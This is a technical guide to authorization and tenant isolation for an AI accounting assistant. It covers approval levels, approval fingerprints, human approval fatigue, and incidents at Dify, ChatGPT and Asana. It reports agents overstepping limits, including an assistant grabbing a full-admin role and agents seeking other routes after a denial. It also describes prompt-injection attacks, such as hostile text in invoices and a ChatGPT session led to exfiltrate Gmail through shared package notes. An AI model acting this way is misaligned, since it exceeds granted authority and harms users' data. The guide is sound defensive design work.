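Four properties of an action matter most: whether the company can undo it, how much money it moves, whether it reaches anyone outside, and whether it changes what someone is allowed to do. For Alder, the rules might look like this:

| Property | Automatic policy decides | The user decides | The owner of the resource decides | The owner and a second person decide |
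|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Alder can restore the earlier state | A follow-up can correct the effect | Alder loses a record for good | Alder loses many records for good |
| Money | None | Up to $100 | $100 to $2,000 | Over $2,000 |
| Outside reach | None | A known contact gets a message | A new contact gets a message, or anyone gets a file | The public gets access |
| Change of privilege | None | A wider token for the user's own task | Access to one document | A role, a spending limit, bank details or the assistant's own rights |

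If the columns count as levels 0 to 3, the strictest property sets the level of the whole action:

level(a) = max(L_undo, L_money, L_reach, L_privilege)

Marking an invoice as disputed is level 0, and telling Marlow when Alder will pay is level 1, so Ana decides. A refund of $480 needs approval from Omar, who owns Alder's payment accounts as finance manager. Changing Marlow's bank details needs two approvers because it determines who receives every later payment, even though it is easy to undo and moves no money by itself. The money rule should count the day's total as well as each refund. Otherwise, ten refunds of $480 could move $4,800 without a second approver.

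Privilege changes need strict control because they can remove the need for later approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which the company's coding assistant had to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. The assistant should not be able to make some changes, such as switching off the audit log or editing the approval rules, no matter who asks.

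Claude Code sorts actions mainly by whether people can review and undo them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools run freely, and so do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier text. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four plainer categories for people who aren't programmers: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

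Someone has to assign each tool to its class. Yan had a language model do this from the tools' descriptions. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its labels matched those of human labellers for the main type of action 90% of the time and for the full set of labels 69% of the time. The model was not given the arguments of a call, so it could not have distinguished a refund of $480 from one of $4,800. Ledgerline has few enough tools for a person to label them all. Ordinary code can then apply the thresholds and refuse any tool without a label.

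### Choosing the approver

Ana should approve an action when the question is whether she asked for it, since only she knows. If the question is whether the firm should accept the cost, the resource's owner should decide. A second approver protects against a careless or dishonest owner, but only if the two decide separately. Nobody should fill two of these roles for the same action. If Omar himself wants a $480 refund, another manager has to approve it.

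Policy should name the approver. If the model can fill in the approver field, hostile text can influence who gets the request. Ledgerline also needs a named deputy for Omar's holidays, and unanswered requests should expire.

An approval request is a message with a recipient, so the recipient check applies to it. If the case for a refund depends on a document Omar isn't allowed to read, the request must not quote that document. Omar can't judge the refund without it, so the request needs a different approver.

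### Rights that nobody holds

As an approver, Omar can confirm an action that policy allows Ana to take only with his agreement, or he can grant her a one-time right that he has the authority to give. In both cases, someone already holds the authority. Neither Ana nor Omar has any right to Birch's contract with Marlow, so if Ana asks for it, Omar's approval must have no effect. If his approval did open the contract, the access would come from the assistant's service identity, and the assistant would be acting as a confused deputy.

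Even after an approval, the assistant can take only actions that both it and the user have the right to take. Inckot's *Who's Driving?*, a vendor's conference talk, describes a gateway that works this way.

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group is drafting a protocol for this, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026). It lets a policy service that refuses a request mark the refusal as one that an approval might resolve. The refusal stands until somebody approves and the policy service makes a new decision. Without the mark, the software must not ask anyone for approval. Ana's attempt to open Birch's contract should therefore end in a plain refusal, with no pointless prompt to Omar.

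Asking a person for approval is one of five outcomes in the control system McGuinness describes in *authorization denied is no longer enough*. The system can also allow an action, deny it, modify it, or defer it until more is known. Ledgerline could defer a refund until the bank confirms the original payment, so that Omar could check the refund against that confirmation.

### A sound approval, step by step

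1. Trusted code stops the tool call before it runs and puts the arguments into a standard form, for example by converting amounts to cents.
2. The policy service refuses the call outright, allows it, or names an approver.
3. Trusted code writes the description from the actual arguments and adds facts from Ledgerline's records, such as the payee's name and the original payment.
4. The approver signs in and reads the description on a page that the authorization server controls, outside the chat.
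5. The server stores the decision with a fingerprint of the exact arguments, an expiry time and a mark that nobody has used it yet.
6. When the call arrives again, the refund tool computes the fingerprint afresh and compares it with the stored one. It checks the expiry and the mark, and looks up the current rights of both Ana and Omar.
7. The tool marks the approval as used in the same database transaction that records the refund, so that two simultaneous calls can't share it.

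Step 3 can go wrong in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A good description for Omar would give the payee, the amount, the payment being reversed and whether Alder could get the money back.

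The page can show the model's explanation beside these facts, labelled as the model's. It should also mark any text that came from outside Alder, because hostile content can mislead an approver as well as a model. An approver can't object to something the description doesn't reveal, such as the revenue figure hidden in a meeting date.

The last two steps matter because presenting an approval should not be enough to get a request through. McGuinness's draft requires the policy service to reject swapped, replayed or expired approvals and to check whether an approval has been withdrawn. The draft's approvals typically cover a class of later requests until they expire, so Ledgerline has to add the single-use rule for refunds. The draft also ties an approval to the subject, the resource and the action, but to further details only if the policy service lists them. If Ledgerline sends the amount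 as a further detail and leaves it off the list, Omar's approval of a $480 refund will also cover one for $4,800.

### The refund of $480

Ana asks the assistant to refund a duplicate payment on the Marlow account. Trusted code computes

F = SHA-256(tenant, user, tool, payment, payee, amount, currency)

with the fields in a fixed order and format. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit number. Changing a single digit of the input gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The fingerprints in this table are shortened and invented.

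| Argument | Call that Omar approved | Later call |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | alder | alder |
| User | ana-207 | ana-207 |
| Tool | refunds.create | refunds.create |
| Payment | P-8841 | P-8841 |
| Payee | Marlow Paper, account ending 3307 | Marlow Paper, account ending 3307 |
| Amount in cents | 48000 | 480000 |
| Currency | USD | USD |
| Fingerprint | 7b1e…c4 | e29a…05 |

Omar approves at 10:04, and the approval expires at 10:19. At 10:06 the assistant calls the refund tool with $4,800. The tool computes the call's fingerprint, finds that it differs from the approved one, and refuses. It would do so whether the model had misread the invoice or followed text hidden in it. The refused call did not use up the approval, so a correct call for $480 at 10:07 goes through. An identical call at 10:08 fails because the approval has already been used. If Alder had withdrawn Ana's right to request refunds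 at 10:05, the 10:07 call would have failed as well.

The refund tool must fetch the approved fingerprint from the authorization server. Anyone who knows the arguments can compute a fingerprint, so one supplied by the assistant doesn't prove that the refund was approved. If the bank connection drops halfway, the tool should retry under the same payment reference so the bank can recognize a duplicate.

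A reviewer can run the example as a test and should change each argument in turn, because a fingerprint that leaves out the payee would still pass a test that changes only the amount. The reviewer should also replay a used approval, present one after its expiry, and have Omar try to approve his own request. All of these calls should fail. The tests don't show whether Omar judged well, because the fingerprints would still match if the first call had named the wrong payee and he had approved it.

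### What an approval record lets an auditor establish

McGuinness lists the minimum contents of a record, including the approval's identifier, the requester, the approved action, its expiry and any withdrawal. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, adds what the person saw and did. Ledgerline needs to record all of this, plus the fingerprint.

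| Field | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the approval and of the original refusal | Which refund this belongs to, and that policy stopped the first attempt |
| Requester, assistant and tenant | Who wanted the refund, which program asked for it and for which firm |
| Approver and sign-in method | Who accepted it, and whether that person had the authority at the time |
| Exact arguments and fingerprint | Whether the refund that ran was the one approved |
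| Text displayed | What the approver could have known |
| Approver's action, such as a button, PIN or hardware key | How the approver confirmed |
| Times of display, decision, expiry and use | Whether the approval came first, and how long the approver took |
| Policy version at approval and at execution | Which rules applied each time |
| Status | Whether anyone withdrew the approval, and whether it ran once |
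| Server's signature | Whether anyone altered the signed fields afterwards |

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the signature shows only that the server recorded a confirmation. It can't show that the person consented, because a compromised server could invent the record and sign it. In their design, the signature covers only the record's identifier, the displayed text, the person's action and the time. If Ledgerline adds the fingerprint as an extra field, that signature won't protect it once someone takes the record out of its token. To protect the fingerprint, Ledgerline can include it in the displayed text or sign it separately.

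### Approvals that arrive later

Omar may be in a meeting when Ana's request arrives. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets a program ask for approval on one device while the person answers on another. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the exchange:

1. The program sends the authorization server a request with a hint that identifies the person.
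2. The server returns a request identifier and its lifetime, and contacts the person's phone.
3. The person signs in there and accepts or refuses.
4. The program collects the tokens by asking repeatedly (by default at least five seconds apart) or after a notice from the server. Alternatively, the server sends the tokens directly.

The identifier stops working once the program has exchanged it for tokens. A short binding message can appear on both devices so that the person can match the prompt to the request. The message is optional in the standard, but ConnectID (2026) requires it in its CIBA profile. A reviewer should ask for it, because without it Omar can't tell two similar prompts apart. The message is too short to replace the full description.

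CIBA suits a person who confirms their own action, such as Ana approving an email from her phone. It works less well when Omar approves Ana's refund, because the token identifies whoever signed in, so the assistant would receive one for Omar. The AuthZEN draft avoids this by having the policy service decide on Ana's request again after Omar's approval is recorded. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which made it a working group draft in June, gives the example of a vendor payment above a threshold. The agent keeps a reference to the pending request, a manager approves through the company's usual process, and the payment proceeds only after a new policy decision. The wait can last for days, and the agent's software can restart in the meantime. The second decision matters more after a longer wait, because people change jobs and suppliers change accounts.

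### The IETF draft on agent operations

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes that a person approve a policy instead of a single call. In its example, a user says "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a rule that allows amounts up to $50 and sends it to the authorization server. The server displays the interpreted request on its own page. If the user accepts, the server registers the rule and issues a token that contains a signed record of the confirmation. The shop then checks each purchase against the rule. An agent can give another agent only a strictly narrower permission than its own. The draft treats the language model as untrusted and the rest of the agent's software as trusted.

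The design shows the agent's interpretation before it acts, which is useful when a word like "cheap" has to become a number. It is looser than a fingerprint, though, because a rule that caps each purchase at $50 doesn't limit the number of purchases. In the example, the displayed text also mentions adding items to a cart, but the proposed rule restricts only the amount. For Omar's refund, the rule would have to specify the payment, the payee and the amount, and allow only one use.

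*Agent Operation Authorization* is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, so it is not a standard. Its second revision appeared in March 2026 with an expiry date of 17 September, and no newer version had appeared by 1 September. Its ideas have since moved into separate drafts by the same people on policy, evidence and delegation, which the July draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* combines. That framework expires in January 2027, and the evidence draft on 25 December 2026. A supplier that claims to support the March draft is therefore following a text that is abandoned or, at best, superseded.

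### How people handle permission prompts

Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, because most commands are harmless. But by June, 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

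Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, so Omar may well take more care with Alder's money, but even the 17% catch rate early in a session is very low.

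Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the file-damage reports, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under deadlines. A long history of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts an action, and Ledgerline shouldn't automatically relax its rules on that basis.

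Fewer prompts don't necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance: allow, ask or never. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those who relied on the model's review.

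The reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The group had 35 people, each with seven unrequested actions, so about 60% of those actions went through. The group that had to review every action let through about 40%, far better than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants saw few prompts, with everyday consequences, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

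The kind of approval request also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must come from taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Still, a plan describes what is about to happen in terms people can assess. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

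### Where each view of approvals fits

Some engineers see human approval as the last check before irreversible harm, while others think frequent prompts are a formality that shifts blame to the user. The evidence supports the first view for some actions and the second for others.

Approval is worth requiring when an action is rare, hard to undo and dependent on something a person knows. Refunds over $100, new bank details, permanent deletions and role changes all qualify. Automated review doesn't remove the need for approval. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone too far, mostly because it detected the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer instruction as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

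Searches, drafts and labels fit the second view. Code can allow or refuse them from permissions alone, and prompting for approval only gets people used to clicking yes. Suppose Alder's staff cause 300 tool calls a day, of which 270 are of this kind, 26 are messages or small refunds, and four need Omar's approval. Asking about every call produces 300 prompts. Skipping the 270 leaves 30, four of which go to Omar. Routine messages to known contacts are the hardest to classify, because they are frequent and can't be recalled. A model could review some of them if code still enforces the recipient check and the destination allowlist.

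When someone refuses an action, the system must also block other ways of achieving the same effect. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents look for another route when someone denies permission. If Omar rejects a refund, the assistant should not be able to issue a credit note for the same amount. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Ledgerline could end a task after repeated refusals.

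Alder can test whether Omar's approvals have become a formality. It can occasionally send him a request that he ought to reject, such as a refund to a payee that doesn't match the original payment, with the payment system disconnected so that no money is sent if he approves it. Alder can also check his approval records. If Omar has accepted every request for six months and usually takes two seconds, Ledgerline shouldn't count his approval as a control.

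## Where can content cross from one tenant to another?

Tokens, filters and approvals act on a request while it is running. After Ana gets her answer, copies of Alder's text remain in places those checks may not cover, such as a cache of recent answers or an error log. If Birch's requests use the same places, someone at Birch can receive Alder's text without searching for it. A reviewer therefore needs a list of everything the tenants share and what keeps their content apart in each place.

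### The inventory of shared state

The reviewer builds the list by following one request from Ana and noting every component that still holds part of it an hour later. The engineers then add components that a single request doesn't reach, such as nightly jobs and test systems. Depending on the place, the separation between tenants relies on a key (the value software uses to store and retrieve an item), a check, or a machine that serves only one tenant.

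| Shared store or service | What should separate tenants | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | A mandatory filter, or an index for each tenant | An older search route has no filter |
| Result and answer caches | A key with the tenant, the user and their current permissions | The key is the question alone |
| Model server's prompt cache | A secret value for each tenant, or a cache for each | All tenants share one cache, and response times reveal matches |
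| Conversation memory | A key with both tenant and user | The key is an email address that one person uses at two firms |
| Uploaded files | An ownership check on every read | Anyone with the file's identifier can open it |
| Code sandboxes | A new sandbox for each session, deleted afterwards | Sessions reuse a sandbox or can reach each other's |
| Internal package services | Read-only access from sandboxes | One sandbox can leave data there for another |
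| Logs and traces | A tenant label on each entry, and an ownership check on settings | One tenant can redirect another's records |
| Test datasets | Invented data | Engineers copy in real conversations |

Conversation memory can carry content between tenants when one person works for both, as the accountant does for Alder and Birch. If the assistant stores what it learns about the accountant under their name alone, a note made during Alder's month-end closing can appear in a conversation about Birch. The retriever isn't involved, so its filter can't prevent this.

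Test datasets are easy to forget because they sit outside the running service. An engineer investigating a wrong answer may save Ana's conversation as a test case. If a colleague later copies it into the system prompt as a sample answer, every conversation at Birch will start with Alder's figures in the model's context.

### A cache that stores answers by question

Suppose Ledgerline saves money by storing answers to common questions. At 9:00 Ana asks how much "we" still owe Marlow Paper. The retriever applies its filter correctly, and the assistant replies that Alder owes $6,200. The application stores the reply under a fingerprint of the question. At 9:10 a clerk at Birch types the same words, and the application returns the stored reply with Alder's figure.

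The clerk's token was valid and the filter had no fault. The retriever simply never ran, so its log has no entry for the clerk's question, and a reviewer who reads only that log will find nothing wrong. Adding the tenant to the key fixes this case but leaves others:

| Cache key | The clerk at Birch repeats Ana's question | Ana repeats a question of Omar's | Ana repeats her own question after losing access |
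|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Alder's answer | Omar's answer | Old answer |
| Tenant, question | New answer | Omar's answer | Old answer |
| Tenant, user, question | New answer | New answer | Old answer |
| Tenant, user, permission version, question | New answer | New answer | New answer |

The permission version is a counter that Ledgerline raises whenever Alder changes anyone's rights. Trusted code must take the tenant and user from the verified token, as the retriever does.

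Safer keys make the cache less useful. If ten people at each of two firms ask the same question once, the assistant must generate one answer if the cache key contains only the question, two if it also includes the tenant, and 20 if it includes the user. Ledgerline can recover much of the saving within a firm by storing, with each answer, a list of every passage the model received. The application can then reuse the answer for a colleague who is currently allowed to read all of those passages. Checking five passages takes far less time than running the model again. This works only for the opening question of a conversation, because later answers also depend on the earlier turns. Omar may get a less complete answer because it leaves out a contract only he can read, but this doesn't leak anything.

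Even a cache key with the right parts can collide with another tenant's key. If the software joins the tenant and user numbers without a separator, tenant 1 and user 23 produce the same text as tenant 12 and user 3. Semantic caches, which match questions of similar meaning, can also mix tenants. Adding the word "Alder" to a question before the software converts it to a vector barely changes the vector, so Birch's version may still match. The lookup must therefore require an exact match on the tenant.

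### Timing leaks through the prompt cache

Model servers keep another kind of cache. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and the server can store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. Customers who share the cache can't read each other's text from it, but an answer starts sooner when the prompt matches, so they can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether anyone recently sent a prompt that began that way.

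In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether commercial providers share prompt caches between customers. They used a statistical test to compare response times for prompts that another account had just sent with times for new prompts. They detected shared caches at seven providers, including OpenAI. After they notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations. The measurements date from 2024, so a reviewer should ask each provider for its current policy.

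A provider's fix may not separate Alder from Birch, because both firms' prompts reach the provider through Ledgerline's account. Ledgerline has to separate them itself. Trusted code can insert a random secret for each tenant after the common system prompt and before any private text. Prompts from different tenants then match only up to the secret, and Ledgerline still avoids reprocessing the system prompt. If Ledgerline runs its own model server, it may be able to separate tenants with a setting. For example, the open-source server vLLM accepts a "salt" with each request and reuses stored work only between requests with the same salt.

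This leak is less urgent than a bad answer cache. An attacker can use it only to confirm a guess, and the guess has to match the private text exactly from the start of the prompt. Long contracts are safe in practice, but a standard form with one unknown price may not be. The attacker also needs to control how the prompt begins, which Ledgerline's users can't do as long as the server assembles the prompt.

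### Dify: traces, files and plugins

Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications. Companies can install it themselves or use a shared cloud service where anyone can register for free. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026), published on 22 June, describes four flaws in Dify, three of which crossed tenant boundaries on the shared service. Shani and Zaban work for Zafran, which sells security products.

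| Component | What Dify failed to check | What someone could reach | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace settings | Whether the application belonged to the caller's tenant | Other tenants' conversations | 1.14.2 |
| Document preview | Whether the caller had any right to the document | The first 3,000 characters of other tenants' documents | 1.14.2 |
| Files attached to messages | Whether the file belonged to the user | Other users' files within one tenant | 1.14.0 |
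| Plugin service | Whether a request stayed inside the caller's tenant | Internal functions, mainly performance data | 1.15.0 |

The trace flaw was the most damaging. A trace records how an application handled a request, including the user's messages and the model's replies, and developers often send traces to an outside monitoring service. OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that Dify let a developer choose that service for an application without checking which tenant owned the application. An outsider could therefore have another tenant's conversations sent to their own monitoring account, and new messages would keep arriving. This worked for any application the outsider could open as an ordinary user, including all public ones.

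Ledgerline could make the same mistake even with strong filters on every search, because a trace copies the conversation after retrieval. The reviewer should ask who can change where traces are sent, and treat that setting as an egress route that needs an approval point.

Both file flaws arose because Dify checked file permissions only indirectly. It normally decides who may open a file by checking who may see the conversation the file belongs to, then issues a signed link that expires after five minutes by default. The preview function skipped these steps and required only the file's identifier. The message function let a user attach another user's file to a new message, and a chatbot that could read files would then reveal its contents. The message function checked the tenant, so OSV's *CVE-2026-41950* (2026) limits that flaw to users within one tenant. Dify's identifiers are long and random,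 so an attacker had to obtain one first, but identifiers turn up in browser histories and in data from other leaks. At Ledgerline, the file store should look up the owner on every read, even when the caller already knows the identifier.

The plugin flaw had the highest severity score, 9.4 out of 10, but the smallest demonstrated effect. Plugins add functions to Dify, and an internal service runs them for all tenants. That service relied on the public-facing part of Dify to put the correct tenant into each internal address, but the public-facing part also copied unchecked text from the user's request into the address, so a request could leave its own tenant's area. Shani and Zaban could reach little beyond performance data, but they call the fault architectural because any new function in the internal service might become reachable too. VulnCheck's *Dify v1.14.1 Path Traversal via Plugin Daemon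 Internal API Access* (2026) describes the flaw as exploitable by logged-in users, while Shani and Zaban found a route that required no login, though the difference matters little on a service with free registration.

Fixing the flaws took more than six months. The researchers reported the first flaw on 14 December 2025, and Dify released a partial fix on 19 May 2026. When The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in June, the plugin flaw was still open. Dify fixed it on 25 June, more than five weeks after VulnCheck had published a description of it. In the meantime, Shani and Zaban advised companies with their own installations to block suspicious requests at the firewall. They don't report whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

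They also found that, for about 18 months, Dify had opened PDFs with a library that had a publicly known flaw. Files from every tenant go through the same parser, so an attacker who took it over with a malicious PDF might reach every tenant's files. Ledgerline receives PDFs from suppliers every day, so it should add the parser to the inventory and run it in a sandbox.

### ChatGPT: sandboxes joined by a package service

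Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, published a finding on 8 September 2026 about the sandboxes in which ChatGPT runs code. Each account's code runs in its own isolated environment, called a container, and different accounts' containers can't contact one another. The containers also had no direct internet access. When code needed a software package, its container fetched the package from an internal OpenAI service that all the containers shared.

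That service also let a container attach notes to a package. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another account's moments later. They could split larger data into pieces and reassemble it in the other container. The network barrier between containers worked as intended, but both containers could read from and write to the same service.

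The shared notes could expose a victim's data only after the victim's session took in a hostile instruction, for example from a shared conversation or a customized version of ChatGPT. The session would then look in the notes for further instructions, carry them out with the victim's permissions, and leave the result there for the attacker. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account while it answered an ordinary question. It could also access conversation history and uploaded files. The only visible sign was a label beside the answer, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that it appeared after the data had been read.

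A destination allowlist would not have stopped this, because the sandbox needed the package service, so the service would have been on the list, and no data had to go to an outside server. The direct fix is to make such a service read-only for sandboxes. Ledgerline can also put a small program in front of it that forwards only requests for approved packages.

OpenAI instead retired the service involved. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) says the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report. Neither that account nor TechRadar's establishes how long it had been open or whether anyone had abused it. According to medianet, Check Point also says that it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that both cases originated in the same internal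 service. If so, the security of that service affected more than the privacy of ChatGPT's users.

A sandbox for each user can still be too broad. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes an earlier flaw in which all the customized versions of ChatGPT that one person used shared that person's sandbox, so each could read and overwrite files meant for another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. At Ledgerline, the accountant with two clients would have the same problem if the sandbox belonged to the user rather than the session.

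A similar failure may have affected Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) describes misconfigured isolation that let someone find other users' and tenants' Rovo sessions and run code in them. The article is a largely machine-written summary of a Reddit post from 24 September, and it does not confirm a fix.

### Asana: a new route to existing data

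Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organization's data to users from another. According to a timeline by the security company UpGuard, the bug seems to have been there since the release, about five weeks earlier.

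Asana told customers that it took the server down as soon as it discovered the bug, and that it then fixed the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies the company's status notices, lists the server as under maintenance from 5 to 17 June. The notices did not mention a data exposure. On 16 June, 12 days after the discovery, Asana notified every customer that had a user on the MCP server. It also offered them a form to request a list of their users whose data others might have read.

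Asana told BleepingComputer that the exposure affected about 1,000 customers. The product has more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The potentially exposed data included tasks, project details, team information, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) adds that the exposure was limited to data an MCP user had permission to access. That could still be a lot of data, since a manager who connects an AI application may have access to most of a company's projects.

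The boundary between organizations failed in Asana's MCP server, but Asana has not explained how. Lyons notes in The Register that the company's incident report gave no details of the coding error. A consultant told CSO that MCP servers in general have this problem, but that is an outside opinion. Asana says no hack caused the exposure, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another customer's data. Without published access logs, outsiders can't confirm that nobody did.

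Asana has since replaced that server, a beta version, with a second one. Customers had kept the exposed data in Asana for years behind other interfaces, and the exposure came with a new way of reaching it. So if Ledgerline adds an MCP server for its invoices, the review has to treat the server as a new system, with its own entries in the inventory, even though the invoices and their permissions stay the same.

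### Separate deployments, separate indexes or one shared index

The more the tenants share, the more checks have to work. Ledgerline could run a complete copy of its service for each firm, share the application but give each firm its own index, or keep every firm's passages in one index and rely on filters.

| Design | Cost | Reach of one mistake | Ease of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deployments | Highest, because each tenant needs its own servers, updates and monitoring | Usually one tenant, unless the fault is in something the deployments still share | Easiest: show that no credential, network route or shared service connects them |
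| Shared application, separate indexes | Moderate, with one more index to create and back up for each tenant | One search, if a request goes to the wrong index; every tenant, if the code that chooses the index is wrong | Harder: check that code and every other shared store |
| Shared index with filters | Lowest | Potentially every tenant, if one search route lacks its filter | Hardest: check every search route and the label on every passage |

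With 200 tenants, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 pairs in which one tenant could read another's data. A missing filter on a shared index can expose all of these pairs at once, whereas giving one tenant's deployment the password for another's exposes only one.

Dify runs the same code on its shared cloud and on installations that serve a single company, so the two can be compared directly. On the shared cloud, three of the four flaws exposed one customer to another. On a single-company installation, the same flaws could expose colleagues to each other, which may still be serious, but not one company to another. However, the operator of a shared service can fix a flaw for everyone in one update, while each company that runs its own copy has to install the fix itself. Shani and Zaban found tens of thousands of Dify installations reachable from the internet, and any that miss the update remain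 vulnerable.

Content can also cross between separate deployments through services they share. ChatGPT's containers were isolated from one another but still exchanged data through a package service. Two copies of Ledgerline might share a login service, backup store, error log and account with the model provider, and each of these belongs in the inventory.

Ledgerline can make a different choice for each store. With two tenants, it can easily run separate indexes, which remove the risk that a forgotten filter shows Birch's invoices to Alder. Sandboxes should be new for each session however many tenants there are, since reusing one saves only a few seconds of start-up time. Answer caches can stay shared if the keys are right, or Ledgerline can switch them off and pay for the extra model calls. If it grows to hundreds of small firms, one index with a filter enforced by the database becomes the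 practical option, and a full deployment makes sense only for a customer willing to pay for it.

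## What evidence shows that tenants are kept apart?

An inventory of shared stores lists the places where Alder's text could reach Birch. To conclude that the text doesn't reach Birch, a reviewer needs an exact claim to test. "We keep tenants separate" is too vague, because it could mean anything from one filtered search to separate machines.

### The claim

For Ledgerline, the claim is that on every shared path, and for every ordered pair of tenants, nothing the first tenant stores or does affects what the second receives. A path is any store or service in the inventory, such as the search index or the answer cache. The pairs are ordered because a fault can carry Alder's data to Birch without carrying anything back.

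Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for any system that takes commands and shows outputs to users. Let w be the sequence of all commands that everyone has given the system, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands of a group G. Then G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

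out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

If G is everyone at Birch and u is Ana, she must see exactly what she would see if Birch had never used Ledgerline.

Noninterference is a stronger requirement than a rule about who may read which document. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that access-control rules describe a mechanism, and that a system can follow them and still be obviously insecure. The answer cache that used only the question as its key broke no rule about searching, but it violated noninterference because the answer a clerk at Birch received depended on what Ana had asked earlier.

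No shared service meets the definition literally, since a busy morning at Birch can slow Alder's searches. The claim therefore needs to list what counts as "received": text, document identifiers and their order, error messages, files and tool results. Response times are usually excluded, as they were for Arceo and Narsing. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out user authentication, so matching logins to tenants needs its own evidence.

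They also leave out inference from authorized information. Suppose Ledgerline shows each firm the average time that firms using Ledgerline take to pay suppliers. If Alder and Birch are the only tenants, the average is 40 days and Alder takes 30, anyone at Alder can work out that Birch takes 50. The average is also a deliberate flow between tenants, which plain noninterference forbids. Rushby extends the definition to let information pass only through a named component, such as an encryption device between a private network and a public one. Ledgerline should list each such component and what it may release. It should not rely only on tests with the component switched off, because Rushby reports a subtle flaw in proofs that take this approach.

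### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from design | No listed code path reaches the data without the filter | A path nobody listed, or a bug in the layer the argument relies on |
| Negative tests | Specific forbidden requests return nothing | Requests nobody thought of |
| Canary documents | Marked text has reached a place where it shouldn't be | Paraphrases, and documents the system never touched |
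| Production traces | What real requests retrieved | Components that don't log, wrong labels, and faults that haven't happened yet |

Of the four kinds of evidence, only the argument from design can cover requests nobody has made. A single example from any of the other three can refute the claim that tenants are kept apart, but none of them can prove it.

### An argument from design

It would be impossible to check every sequence of commands. Rushby presents a theorem, originally due to Goguen and Meseguer, that reduces the problem to single steps. For Alder, it requires three conditions:

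- What Alder receives depends only on Alder's part of the stored data.
- An action by Alder changes that part in a way that depends on nothing outside it.
- An action by Birch leaves that part unchanged.

If every operation meets these conditions, no sequence of operations lets Birch interfere with Alder. A reviewer can check Ledgerline's operations against this list one at a time. The faulty answer cache breaks the last condition, because a question from Birch can write the cached answer that Ana gets to her next question.

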